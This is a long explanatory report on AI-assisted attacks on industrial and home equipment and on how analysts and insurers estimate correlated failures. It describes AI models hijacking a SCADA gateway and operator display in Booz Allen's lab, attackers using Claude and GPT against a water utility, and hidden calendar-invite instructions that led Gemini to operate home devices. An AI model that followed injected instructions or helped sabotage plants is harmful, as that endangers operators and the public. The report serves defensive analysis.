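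A person had to approve every use of a flaw and every action that could have a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). By refusing a bad request, that person could prevent a mistake that would damage the equipment or reveal the intrusion. The eight successes out of eight therefore don't show how often an AI would succeed alone. But the models did the searching, planning and troubleshooting themselves, which normally takes several specialists days.

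The laboratory used a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software through which operators monitor and control a plant. A model found that one SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 devices without breaking into each one.

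The same model took over the operators' display. Its first attempt failed because it changed the wrong version of the screen, but it found the version in use and tried again. It also wrote that an intruder could command the controllers while making the screens show false information. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that this was only an inference, and that the test did not show false measurements deceiving operators. The French freezer attack gives some reason to take the danger seriously, since the intruders disabled alarms at some shops.

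The models could also tell what some of the equipment was for. Using only network traffic, one model recognized a protective relay, which disconnects a circuit when it detects an electrical fault, and marked it as critical to safety. Intruders have often lacked this kind of knowledge, so a model that supplies it could make sabotage easier for people who know little about industrial equipment. However, recognizing a relay requires much less knowledge than predicting how a whole chemical plant will react when the relay trips.

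The laboratory's firewalls, security software and segmentation (dividing the network into separate parts) delayed the models or blocked particular actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run the models could not start a motor remotely because someone had set it to accept only local control. The models often found another way, and they were harder to detect when they used connections that the equipment already trusted. They relied mostly on factory passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, so a skilled engineer could have done the same things more slowly.

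Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services for industrial networks. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) describes products that the firm markets against attackers who use AI. The firm calls its results preliminary. It chose the objectives itself and has not named the two models it used, so the tests are hard for others to repeat. The robotic arm did move, so the basic finding does not depend on anyone's judgement, but outsiders cannot tell how difficult the eight objectives were or how closely the laboratory resembles an average plant.

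### Different models and different machines

AI models differ widely in how well they can plan an attack on a plant. The cybersecurity firm Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them to plan attacks. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Among open-weight models, the best from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

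A worm like Guan's needs a model it can carry with it, and in the Frenos study open-weight models, which anyone can copy, did much worse than commercial ones. The commercial models run on servers where their makers can refuse requests or close an account. No published test has involved a worm that both supports itself on captured machines and operates industrial equipment. The gap may not last, because open-weight models are improving and Guan's team got far more out of a small model than earlier evaluations had.

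The refusals that AI makers build into their models are not very dependable either. In Booz Allen's earlier comparison, one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a closely related model tuned for security work carried out the same task.

The 90% figure counts plans that looked workable in a simulation. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said that its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

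Adapting an attack from one machine to another can also go wrong. The security firm Forescout used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help adapt an attack on one WAGO industrial controller to a different WAGO model. The process still needed considerable human guidance and accidentally destroyed some of the hardware, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). Many such accidents would defeat an AI's attempt to take over controllers unnoticed, though they would serve an intruder who only wanted to cause damage.

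### AI in attacks on real plants

In 2025 and 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated with Gambit Security and found that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the office networks, write tools, try passwords and move from one computer to the next. One tool had 17,000 lines of code, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

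Claude recognized on its own that one system in the utility's network was connected to the water equipment and might be an important target. It then looked for a way through to the industrial side. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls or used a new method of attacking industrial equipment. The AI mainly sped up the use of methods that were already public.

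The attack in Monterrey failed at the boundary between the office network and the machinery, while the attack in the Booz Allen laboratory crossed it. Real utilities may be better protected than the laboratory was, but one failure is weak evidence for that. The attacker in Monterrey may also have used older models than the ones Booz Allen tested several months later.

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency and four other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs for Siemens industrial controllers. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes how the attackers look for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet, then contact them with AI-written programs that resemble ordinary monitoring tools. These programs can read and change what is stored in a controller, including the instructions that run the plant. The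 main targets have been in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The agencies think the attackers are studying the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports mainly reconnaissance and testing so far, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Some press coverage gives AI a larger role than the agencies do. For example, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* refers to AI systems that can combine several attacks to gain control of a controller, while the agencies' advisory describes people who use AI to write and improve their programs.

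The agencies say that AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such programs. This is plausible, given what the models did in the laboratory. If so, more people can attempt an attack, which is a different danger from one AI system controlling the equipment itself. If a hundred groups each use AI to attack a few plants, the total damage could be large without any central command.

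Attackers have also done physical damage, apparently without AI. In the six months before the Booz Allen report, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. Investigators may not always be able to tell whether AI was involved, because a program written by an AI can look much like one written by a person.

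### AI that companies connect to their equipment

An AI that has its owner's permission to operate equipment does not need any of the skills in these tests. In 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, surveyed organizations with industrial equipment about this. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* reports that 37% had introduced or were trying out AI for automation, production or process control. Of the AI systems in regular operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so.

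These percentages apply only to organizations that already run AI in their plants. Even if all of the 37% had it in regular operation, only about 10% of the organizations surveyed would have an AI that they knew could send commands (0.37 × 0.26). The share would be about 19% if the AI in every uncertain case could also send them. The respondents may also not be typical, since people who answer a survey on AI threats are probably more interested in the subject than most.

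A plant may get its AI from one company, run it on another's cloud servers and connect it to machinery from a third. The uncertainty arises because, according to the SANS report, none of these companies documents whether the combined system can send commands to the plant's controls. An owner might therefore let an AI send such commands without having decided to.

"AI" in a factory can also mean very different kinds of software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* says that its advice may also apply to systems that use traditional statistics or simple logical rules. A statistical program that adjusts a furnace can set a bad temperature, but it cannot plan an intrusion or decide to contact another factory. The SANS figures do not separate such programs from language models that can use many tools.

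Even a limited program can cause harm if it makes a mistake or an intruder gains control of it. It might set a temperature or pressure beyond what the equipment can stand, or change it faster than the process can follow, causing the plant to shut down. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking an AI's settings against the equipment's limits, as control systems already do with settings entered by a person. He also wants to limit how quickly values can change and require a person to approve any change that affects safety.

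### Hidden instructions to a home assistant

Language models have a weakness that older control programs do not. They receive both their owner's instructions and the material they are supposed to work on as text, and cannot always distinguish the two. Someone who can get text into the model's input may therefore be able to make it follow their instructions, a technique called prompt injection.

In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Google's assistant, Gemini, operate devices in a home. In their study, *Invitation Is All You Need*, someone in a flat in Tel Aviv asked Gemini about the week's appointments, and it read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. It later turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler. Gemini had permission to operate these devices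 and sent them ordinary commands, so the researchers controlled them without breaking into any of them or stealing a password.

The researchers had told Google about the problem months earlier, and Google added protections, including more requests for the user's confirmation. These protections make an attack harder, but the AI system can still treat text it reads as instructions.

An attacker could send the same invitation to a million people at little cost. Only some of them would have an assistant allowed to operate devices, and it would act only after they asked it something that made it read the invitation. The commands would therefore arrive at different times in different homes. This would make the attack poorly suited to disturbing a power grid, but it could still help burglars by opening shutters.

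Hidden instructions may also be able to spread by themselves. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one AI email assistant to another through the messages they forwarded. If some of those assistants could also operate equipment, the instruction might reach devices whose owners had never received anything from the attacker.

The company that runs an assistant can reach its customers' devices much more directly. It can change the model or its standing instructions for every home at once, so a mistake or an intruder on its servers could affect far more than the 7,000 households whose vacuum cleaners responded to one man's app.

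## How do analysts calculate the chance that many systems fail together?

Suppose each of a million connected devices has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 10,000 will fail. If the devices fail independently, the number will be close to 10,000 almost every year. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from the average, is about 100, so even 10,500 failures would be extremely unlikely.

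The correlation between two devices, written ρ (rho), is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together. With a very slight correlation of ρ = 0.01 between every pair, the average is still 10,000 failures, but the standard deviation rises to about 9,950. A year with 30,000 failures would then be unusual but not astonishing.

The square of the standard deviation, called the variance, is

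n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of devices and p is each one's chance of failure. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent devices. Here it is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900, and the square root of that is about 100. The bracket adds the effect of the pairs. Each device has 999,999 others that it might fail together with, so even a tiny correlation counts almost a million times. In this example the bracket comes to about 10,001, which makes the standard deviation 100 times as large. A correlation of one in a million would already double the variance.

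Adding devices to a fleet does not reduce this risk. If failures are independent, a larger fleet has a steadier failure rate because chance variations average out. But if failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures stays near 1% of the fleet, whether it has one million devices or ten million.

The formula measures the spread of outcomes but does not give the chance of any particular disaster. Two hypothetical fleets of a million devices, with the same p and ρ, show why. In the first fleet, the devices have good and bad years together, so the failure rate varies smoothly around 1%. If the rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for a varying rate, more than 50,000 devices fail in about one year in 150, but all million practically never fail in the same year. In the second fleet, devices fail independently, except that about once in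 10,000 years a single fault stops all of them. Years with more than 50,000 failures are far rarer in this fleet, but when one occurs, every device fails. Twenty years of records from the second fleet would very probably contain no sign of the shared fault.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers who design safety equipment usually work with two or three units rather than a million, and they describe dependence more simply. They developed the beta-factor model for nuclear plants in the 1970s. In this model, a unit fails either from a cause that affects it alone or from one that disables all the units at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's failures that have a shared cause.

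Take two controllers, each with a 0.001 chance of failing during some period. If they failed independently, both would fail with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the sum is

- shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- separate failures at the same time: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- total: about 0.0000509

That is about 51 times the figure for independent controllers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third identical controller would barely help, because the chance of total failure in the beta-factor model would stay at about 0.00005. If the controllers failed independently, it would fall to one in a billion. The money for a third controller might be better spent on a different make for the second one or on a separate power supply.

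For rare failures like these, β is almost equal to the correlation ρ between the two units. Even a correlation of 0.05 therefore makes the units about fifty times more likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause disables every unit. This is reasonable for two controllers in one cabinet, but it would greatly overstate the danger for a large and varied population. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 was clearly a shared cause, yet it crashed less than 1% of Windows machines. More detailed versions of the model have separate shares for causes that disable two units, three units and so on, but each extra share needs its own data.

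### Programs written by different people

One way to reduce β might be to have separate teams write the software for each controller. In multi-version (or N-version) programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The Airbus A310 used a related scheme for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings. It ran two separately written programs and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long.

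Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a simplified missile defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

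Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the student with the most experience of real-time systems had several of these shared faults.

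Eckhardt and Lee explained that programs can fail together even if their programmers never had contact, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Two such programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the same idea as an equation. The chance of a joint failure is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across inputs, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both programs.

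Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they interpreted their results cautiously. They wrote that multi-version programming might still work but be less reliable than the theory of independence predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

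### The 2026 repetitions with AI-written code

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so developers used the method only for a few critical systems. AI coding tools have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, therefore repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. The models came from several companies. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

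| | People, 1986 | AI coding tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI-written programs again failed together more often than independence would predict, by a factor of roughly four, compared with roughly ten for the students' programs. This difference is weak evidence that AI tools share fewer faults than people do. In each experiment a single poor program accounts for about 70% or more of the expected joint failures, so one different program could change the factor a good deal. Shape of Code also points out that later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the one in 1986.

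Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs written by different companies' models, in all three languages, made this mistake and failed on almost exactly the same 419 inputs. The researchers traced a few other failures to an ambiguity in the specification's rule for comparing angles. This differs somewhat from the view of Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification and thought it was not to blame for their students' shared faults.

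Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. But in the worst groups, at least two of the three programs made the circle mistake, so the wrong answer won the vote and each group failed 419 times.

The missile problem is a single task whose specification has been public for decades. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve AI models in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. When five programs voted, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only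 24% of that improvement. Changing the programming language made little difference, and changing the model's instructions made almost none.

The programs' mistakes also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows. This matters for embedded computers because faults that survive ordinary testing, such as the overflow due in 2038, tend to involve unusual inputs.

It isn't clear whether better models will make failures more or less alike. In Nogueira's tests, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models, but Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more similar as the models improved. The two studies measured different tasks, and most of Nogueira's models were small or fairly old, so neither settles the question for the tools that device makers now use.

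If two rival makers of freezer controllers use the same AI model to write and check their firmware, a chain that buys from both may get less protection than it expects. Ghanem argues more generally that separate ownership and staff used to be a reasonable sign that organisations judged independently, but two companies can have both and still rely on the same model. He also warns that when one family of models writes, defends and tests a program, it may miss the same flaws in all three tasks, though he describes this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly. A conventional analysis tool or a mathematical proof would be a more independent check for the kinds of fault it covers.

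### When does a worm spread?

The calculations so far apply to devices that fail from the same cause without affecting one another. A worm spreads from device to device, so it needs a different calculation, which comes from the study of epidemics. Analysts estimate R, the average number of devices that an infected device infects before someone cleans it or switches it off, while nearly all vulnerable devices are still uninfected. If R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm dies out, whereas an R above 1 means that infections can grow until uninfected vulnerable devices start to run out.

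For a worm that contacts random internet addresses, R is the number of attempts per second, times the share of addresses that have a vulnerable device, times the number of seconds for which a device stays infected. Suppose there are 600,000 vulnerable devices, about as many as Mirai took over at its peak, among 4.3 billion addresses. An infected device makes ten attempts a second and stays infected for a day. Then

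R = 10 × (600,000 ÷ 4,300,000,000) × 86,400 ≈ 120

To stop this invented worm, defenders would have to reduce the vulnerable devices to about 5,000, or clean each infected one within 12 minutes.

Near the threshold, small changes in R have large effects. With R = 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one device infects ten on average, including the first. If cleaned devices cannot be reinfected, a worm that gets established eventually infects about 31% of the vulnerable devices with R = 1.2 and about 80% with R = 2. Mirai could reinfect a device after a restart. In that case the infection persists, and with R = 2 about half of the vulnerable devices are infected at any time.

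The formula assumes that an infected device can reach every vulnerable one equally easily, which is often untrue. A new way past home routers, like the one Kimwolf used, can raise R overnight even though the devices have not changed. A worm that can exploit many different flaws, like the one that Guan and colleagues built with a language model, has more potential victims and so a higher R if everything else is equal. But their worm was also slow, which lowers R because a slow worm infects fewer machines before somebody cleans the first ones.

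Devices that all accept commands from one server have no such threshold to protect them. The intruders who disabled Viasat's modems, for example, did not need one modem to infect another.

### Networks that depend on each other

Cascading failures also have a threshold. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version in *Nature*, 2010) studies two networks whose members depend on each other. In its example of a power network and a communication network, the computers need electricity from the power stations, and the power stations need the computers to control them.

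The model has two networks, one of power stations and one of the computers that form a communication network, and the nodes within each are linked at random. Every node depends on exactly one node in the other network and stops if that node stops. A node also stops if it loses its connection to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The researchers remove some power stations at random, which stops the computers that depend on them. This may split the communication network, and the computers in the smaller fragments also stop. The power stations that depend on those computers then fail, and failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes stop.

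Suppose that nodes have four links on average. A single random network of this kind keeps a large connected cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, or 1 − 1/4. For the two dependent networks, the critical loss is

1 − 2.4554 ÷ 4 ≈ 39%

of the nodes in one of them. The collapse is also far more sudden. The working cluster in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as nodes disappear. In the dependent networks, about 31% of nodes are still working just before the critical point, and practically none just after it. An operator who watched the number of working nodes might therefore get little warning.

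Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected nodes, or hubs, protect dependent networks less than expected. Hubs keep a single network connected when random nodes fail, but a hub in a dependent network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

These results depend on assumptions that later researchers have relaxed one by one. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) lets smaller clusters keep working, as a town with its own generator might. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives nodes several suppliers instead of one. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a finding by three of the original researchers that weaker dependence between the networks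 can make the collapse gradual instead of sudden.

Real equipment often depends on its network less than the original model assumes. The wind turbines that lost their monitoring in the Viasat attack kept generating electricity, as did the Polish wind and solar farms in 2025, although all of them would have stopped in the model.

The model can also underestimate the risk, because it represents only whether nodes are connected. A line can overload while every connection is intact, and Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025 because the voltage rose too high. The sudden collapse in the model is therefore more useful as a warning about mutual dependence than as an estimate of how many failures a particular country could survive.

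### The argument about monoculture

In September 2003, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the world had become dangerously dependent on Microsoft's software. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the attacker hardly had to guess what software the next computer ran. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's market power published the report, but said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

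Geer and colleagues distinguished between spare equipment and varied equipment. A second computer protects against a random breakdown of the first, but if both have the same flaw, one attack can disable both. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the installed computers in any critical industry or government. Geer said elsewhere that a world running only Linux would be just as bad, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

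According to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, Scott Charney of Microsoft replied that two operating systems would not be nearly enough. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably, so he reasoned that the world would need millions of operating systems. A contributor to NANOG's *Diversity as defense*, a discussion among network operators, made a similar point about the Code Red worm, which did heavy damage although only 23% to 24% of servers ran the Microsoft software it attacked.

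The epidemic formula helps explain why both sides had a point. If half of the vulnerable devices switch to a system without the flaw, R halves. For the invented worm above, R would fall from 120 to 60, so the 50% limit would protect the devices that switched, but the worm would still infect nearly all the others. Stopping the spread would take more than 120 equally common systems with no shared flaws, which is far fewer than millions but far more than any industry is likely to maintain.

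Using several systems instead of one makes a total loss much less likely, but it does not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose that any one system has a 2% chance each year of an attack that disables every device running it. If all devices run the same system, there is a 2% chance of losing all of them. With four equally common systems, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least a quarter of the devices rises to about 8%, while the chance of losing all of them in the same year falls to less than one in six million. That is a good trade for a country's hospitals or power plants, because losing all of them would be much more than four times as bad as losing a quarter. It may not be worth the trouble for a shop that worries mainly about its yearly repair bill.

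The calculation assumes that attacks on the four systems are independent, but an intelligent attacker can make that assumption false. The security researcher Crispin Cowan wrote in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (2003) that two different systems take about twice the effort to defeat, but also about twice the effort to run. Geer and colleagues themselves noted that the Nimda worm could use any of five separate flaws. If AI makes it easy to write an attack for each new model of device, variety will add less to an attacker's work and protect the owner less, but maintaining it will still take the owner extra effort.

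Variety can also lower quality. Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, thought that many programs from one source were more dangerous than shared communication rules, since most flaws come from mistakes in the programs. But he added that developers who support more sets of rules have less time to program each one well. A small company's freezer controller may differ from the market leader's and also be much easier to break into.

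In a 2004 debate with Charney, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*, Geer accepted that moving away from a monoculture would be neither cheap nor easy. They disagreed largely about how much the extra security was worth, and nobody had good figures for that. Buyers of embedded devices may also pay for variety without getting it, if the brands share a library such as Treck's.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

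Each of these calculations is only as good as its inputs, and some of the inputs are very hard to get.

| Calculation | Data it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in a large fleet | Failure counts for the whole fleet over many years | A year adds only one count, however many devices there are |
| Beta factor | Failure reports that identify the cause | Shared causes are rare, and engineers may disagree about which failures share one |
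| Programs written separately | Realistic test inputs and the right answers to them | Very rare joint failures may never occur in testing |
| Worm | The number of vulnerable devices, how fast the worm finds them and how soon owners clean them | The attacker can change the method |
| Dependent networks | A map of what depends on what, with all the backups | The information is divided among many companies |

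Even when failures are accidental, testing cannot establish that an event is extremely rare. After a long run with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the length of the run, at 95% confidence. Showing that two controllers fail together less than once in a million hours would therefore take about three million hours without a joint failure, or more than 340 years for one pair. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests cannot measure reliability at the level that life-critical software requires. They also rejected the usual workaround of combining several less reliable programs and assuming that they fail independently, because no feasible experiment could justify that assumption.

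Records of nationwide mass failures are even shorter. If a kind of attack has not happened in 20 years, the chance of one in any given year could still be as high as 14%, assuming conditions have stayed the same.

Analysts usually haven't calculated this chance for deliberate attacks. On 10 October 2026, an analyst who counted past nationwide attacks on supermarket freezers would have found none. Within five weeks there was a wave in France and another across much of Europe. The attacks began because someone decided to exploit controllers that had been vulnerable for years. Unlike a broken part, an attacker may act because of a war, a political dispute or the chance of a ransom, and may choose the coldest evening of the year.

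Unlike most ordinary accidents, attacks affect one another. Other criminals adapted Mirai's code after it was published, and rivals copied Kimwolf's method. A successful attack can also reduce the danger by prompting others to secure their equipment. Even a complete count of past attacks is therefore weak evidence about the next year, and the records are often incomplete.

Analysts fill most of these gaps with expert judgement. In *Dynamic real-time risk analytics of uncontrollable states in complex internet of things* (2020), Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues examined 12 methods of assessing cyber risk and found no standard way to estimate the risk from connected devices. They noted that existing numerical models take some inputs from expert opinion, which can be subjective. They proposed updating the estimates with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives.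 This helps when evidence arrives often, but with only one large attack in a decade, the estimate still depends mostly on the initial expert opinion.

Analysts can do better by estimating the damage from an attack separately from the chance that one happens, as insurers do when they work from scenarios. To estimate the damage, they can count how many controllers of a certain model are reachable from the open internet and test in a laboratory what a forced defrost does to a cold room. The chance that someone will attack remains a judgement about people, and it is more honest to give it as a wide range than to hide it inside a single yearly figure.

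## How large do insurers expect a joint failure to be, and how far can their estimates be trusted?

Insurers estimate in one case that an extreme malware attack would lead to more than $26 billion in claims, over twice the cyber insurance premiums they collected in a year. Recent failures have cost them far less. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 probably led to claims of $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and the French freezer attack may lead to very few claims, because most cyber insurance doesn't cover spoiled food.

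Insurers call the exposure of many policies to one event "accumulation". A fire in one shop normally leads to one claim, but if an insurer has 300 customers with the same refrigeration controllers, one intruder could cause 300 claims in a night. Snape (2026), in *Supermarket fridge hacks expose a blind spot in cyber insurance portfolios*, describes the recent attacks as a case of accumulation, because the same controllers exposed many policyholders to spoiled stock, damaged equipment and lost trade. The claims may also fall under several types of policy. Pain (2023), in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, notes that some of these were never meant or priced to cover cyberattacks.

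### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model estimates what such an event would cost and how often to expect it. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 food shops. It maps the suppliers they share and finds that 600 shops use one make of refrigeration controller. An analyst then defines an event, such as an intruder forcing those controllers to defrost overnight. The analyst assumes that the intruder reaches 30% of the 600 shops, and that each of these closes for two days, loses €20,000 of trade a day and throws away €50,000 of food. The total loss is

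600 × 0.30 × (2 × €20,000 + €50,000) = €16.2 million

The insurer pays less than that. If each shop bears the first €10,000 of its loss, the claims come to €14.4 million. If the policies also exclude spoiled food, the claims fall to €5.4 million, although the shops have lost just as much.

The analyst repeats this for many events and gives each one a yearly chance. The table shows an invented set of four.

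| Event | Cost to the insurer | Chance per year | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a security program | €5 million | 5% | 6.5% |
| Forced defrosting | €14.4 million | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long outage at a cloud provider | €40 million | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Worm that erases data | €120 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the combined chance of all events that cost at least as much as the one in that row, ignoring years with two events. A loss of €40 million or more has a 0.5% chance each year, so €40 million is called the 1-in-200-year loss. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad. The name can mislead, because a loss of that size has a 14% chance of occurring within 30 years.

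The estimated loss can depend heavily on guesses about how likely rare events are. If the analyst lowers the chance of the cloud outage from 0.4% to 0.3%, the 1-in-200-year loss drops from €40 million to €14.4 million. Commercial models contain far more events, so their results change more smoothly, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. Pain calls cyber models immature and says their results can be volatile and inconsistent.

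Those chances are hard to check against past losses because cyber insurance is only about 30 years old. Even a loss that occurs once in 50 years on average had a 55% chance of not occurring in that time.

### An extreme case for the whole market

*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a model that estimates only the damage. The insurer Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re (which insures insurers) built it around 20,000 invented policies that together resemble the world market. They based the mix on a database of more than 1.2 million policies with $13 billion in premiums.

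The model has three scenarios. In one, attackers put malware into software that many companies get from the same supplier. In another, a worm spreads by itself and reaches the most companies, but does moderate damage to each. In the third, attackers target a single industry, affecting fewer companies but costing each one the most.

For each scenario, the model adds up lost business at companies where the attack succeeds, the cost of investigation and repair at those where it gets only partway, and losses at companies that depend on a victim. The most severe scenario costs insurers more than twice their yearly premiums. With their expenses and a bad year for ordinary claims added, they would spend $3.00 to $3.30 for every dollar of premium. Georgiou concludes that the market would survive.

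The inputs are deliberately extreme, close to the limit of what the three firms thought technically possible. Georgiou says that nobody can estimate the scenarios' probability from current data. The resulting losses are roughly as large as the most extreme losses in commercial models, which Georgiou finds somewhat reassuring. But this agreement is only weak evidence, because all modellers learn from the same few large attacks.

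The scenario aimed at a single industry, which is the closest to the French freezer attack, reached too few companies to produce insured losses as large as those in the other two scenarios. An attack on small shops would cause small insured losses partly because of the mix of policies. Companies with revenue of $1 million or less hold 57% of the policies in the model but pay only 9% of the premiums, while those with more than $1 billion hold 2% and pay 46%.

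### The survey of 93 specialists

Modellers ask experts where data are missing. Munich Re and CyberCube, a company that sells cyber risk models, surveyed 93 cybersecurity specialists for their *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* (2025). Araullo (2025) reports in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* that respondents widely agreed a major malware event could affect 25% of all systems worldwide, with about 15% completely compromised. They saw no plausible scenario in which more than half would be completely compromised.

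These figures are well beyond anything on record, so the specialists were extrapolating from much smaller events. The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of Windows machines, and the highest recent estimate for a botnet, 13.5 million devices, is less than 0.1% of the world's connected devices.

The 93 respondents may have good reasons to expect an upper limit. Computers run different software, some are already protected against any given attack, and many have no connection that an attacker could use. But the respondents' opinions are not independent when most of them have studied the same worms. Surveying more people would reduce the effect of individual quirks but would not correct a mistake that the whole profession shares.

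The sample also leaned towards US organisations and large corporations, according to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*. Specialists at such companies probably took "systems" to mean office computers and servers. Their 25% shouldn't be applied to freezers or cars, although they named industrial and consumer IoT devices as an immediate concern.

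Expert judgement is more useful on matters that specialists deal with regularly. Respondents thought most large cloud outages would last between several hours and a few days, with a small chance of more than 72 hours. They estimated that a one-day outage at a company's most important cloud provider would cost the company about 1% of its annual revenue. A day's sales are only about 0.27% of annual revenue, so most of the estimated cost must come from other losses, such as repairs or customers who don't return. Insurers can check this estimate against claims after the next outage, but they have no similar way to check the 50% limit.

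### The scenarios at Lloyd's

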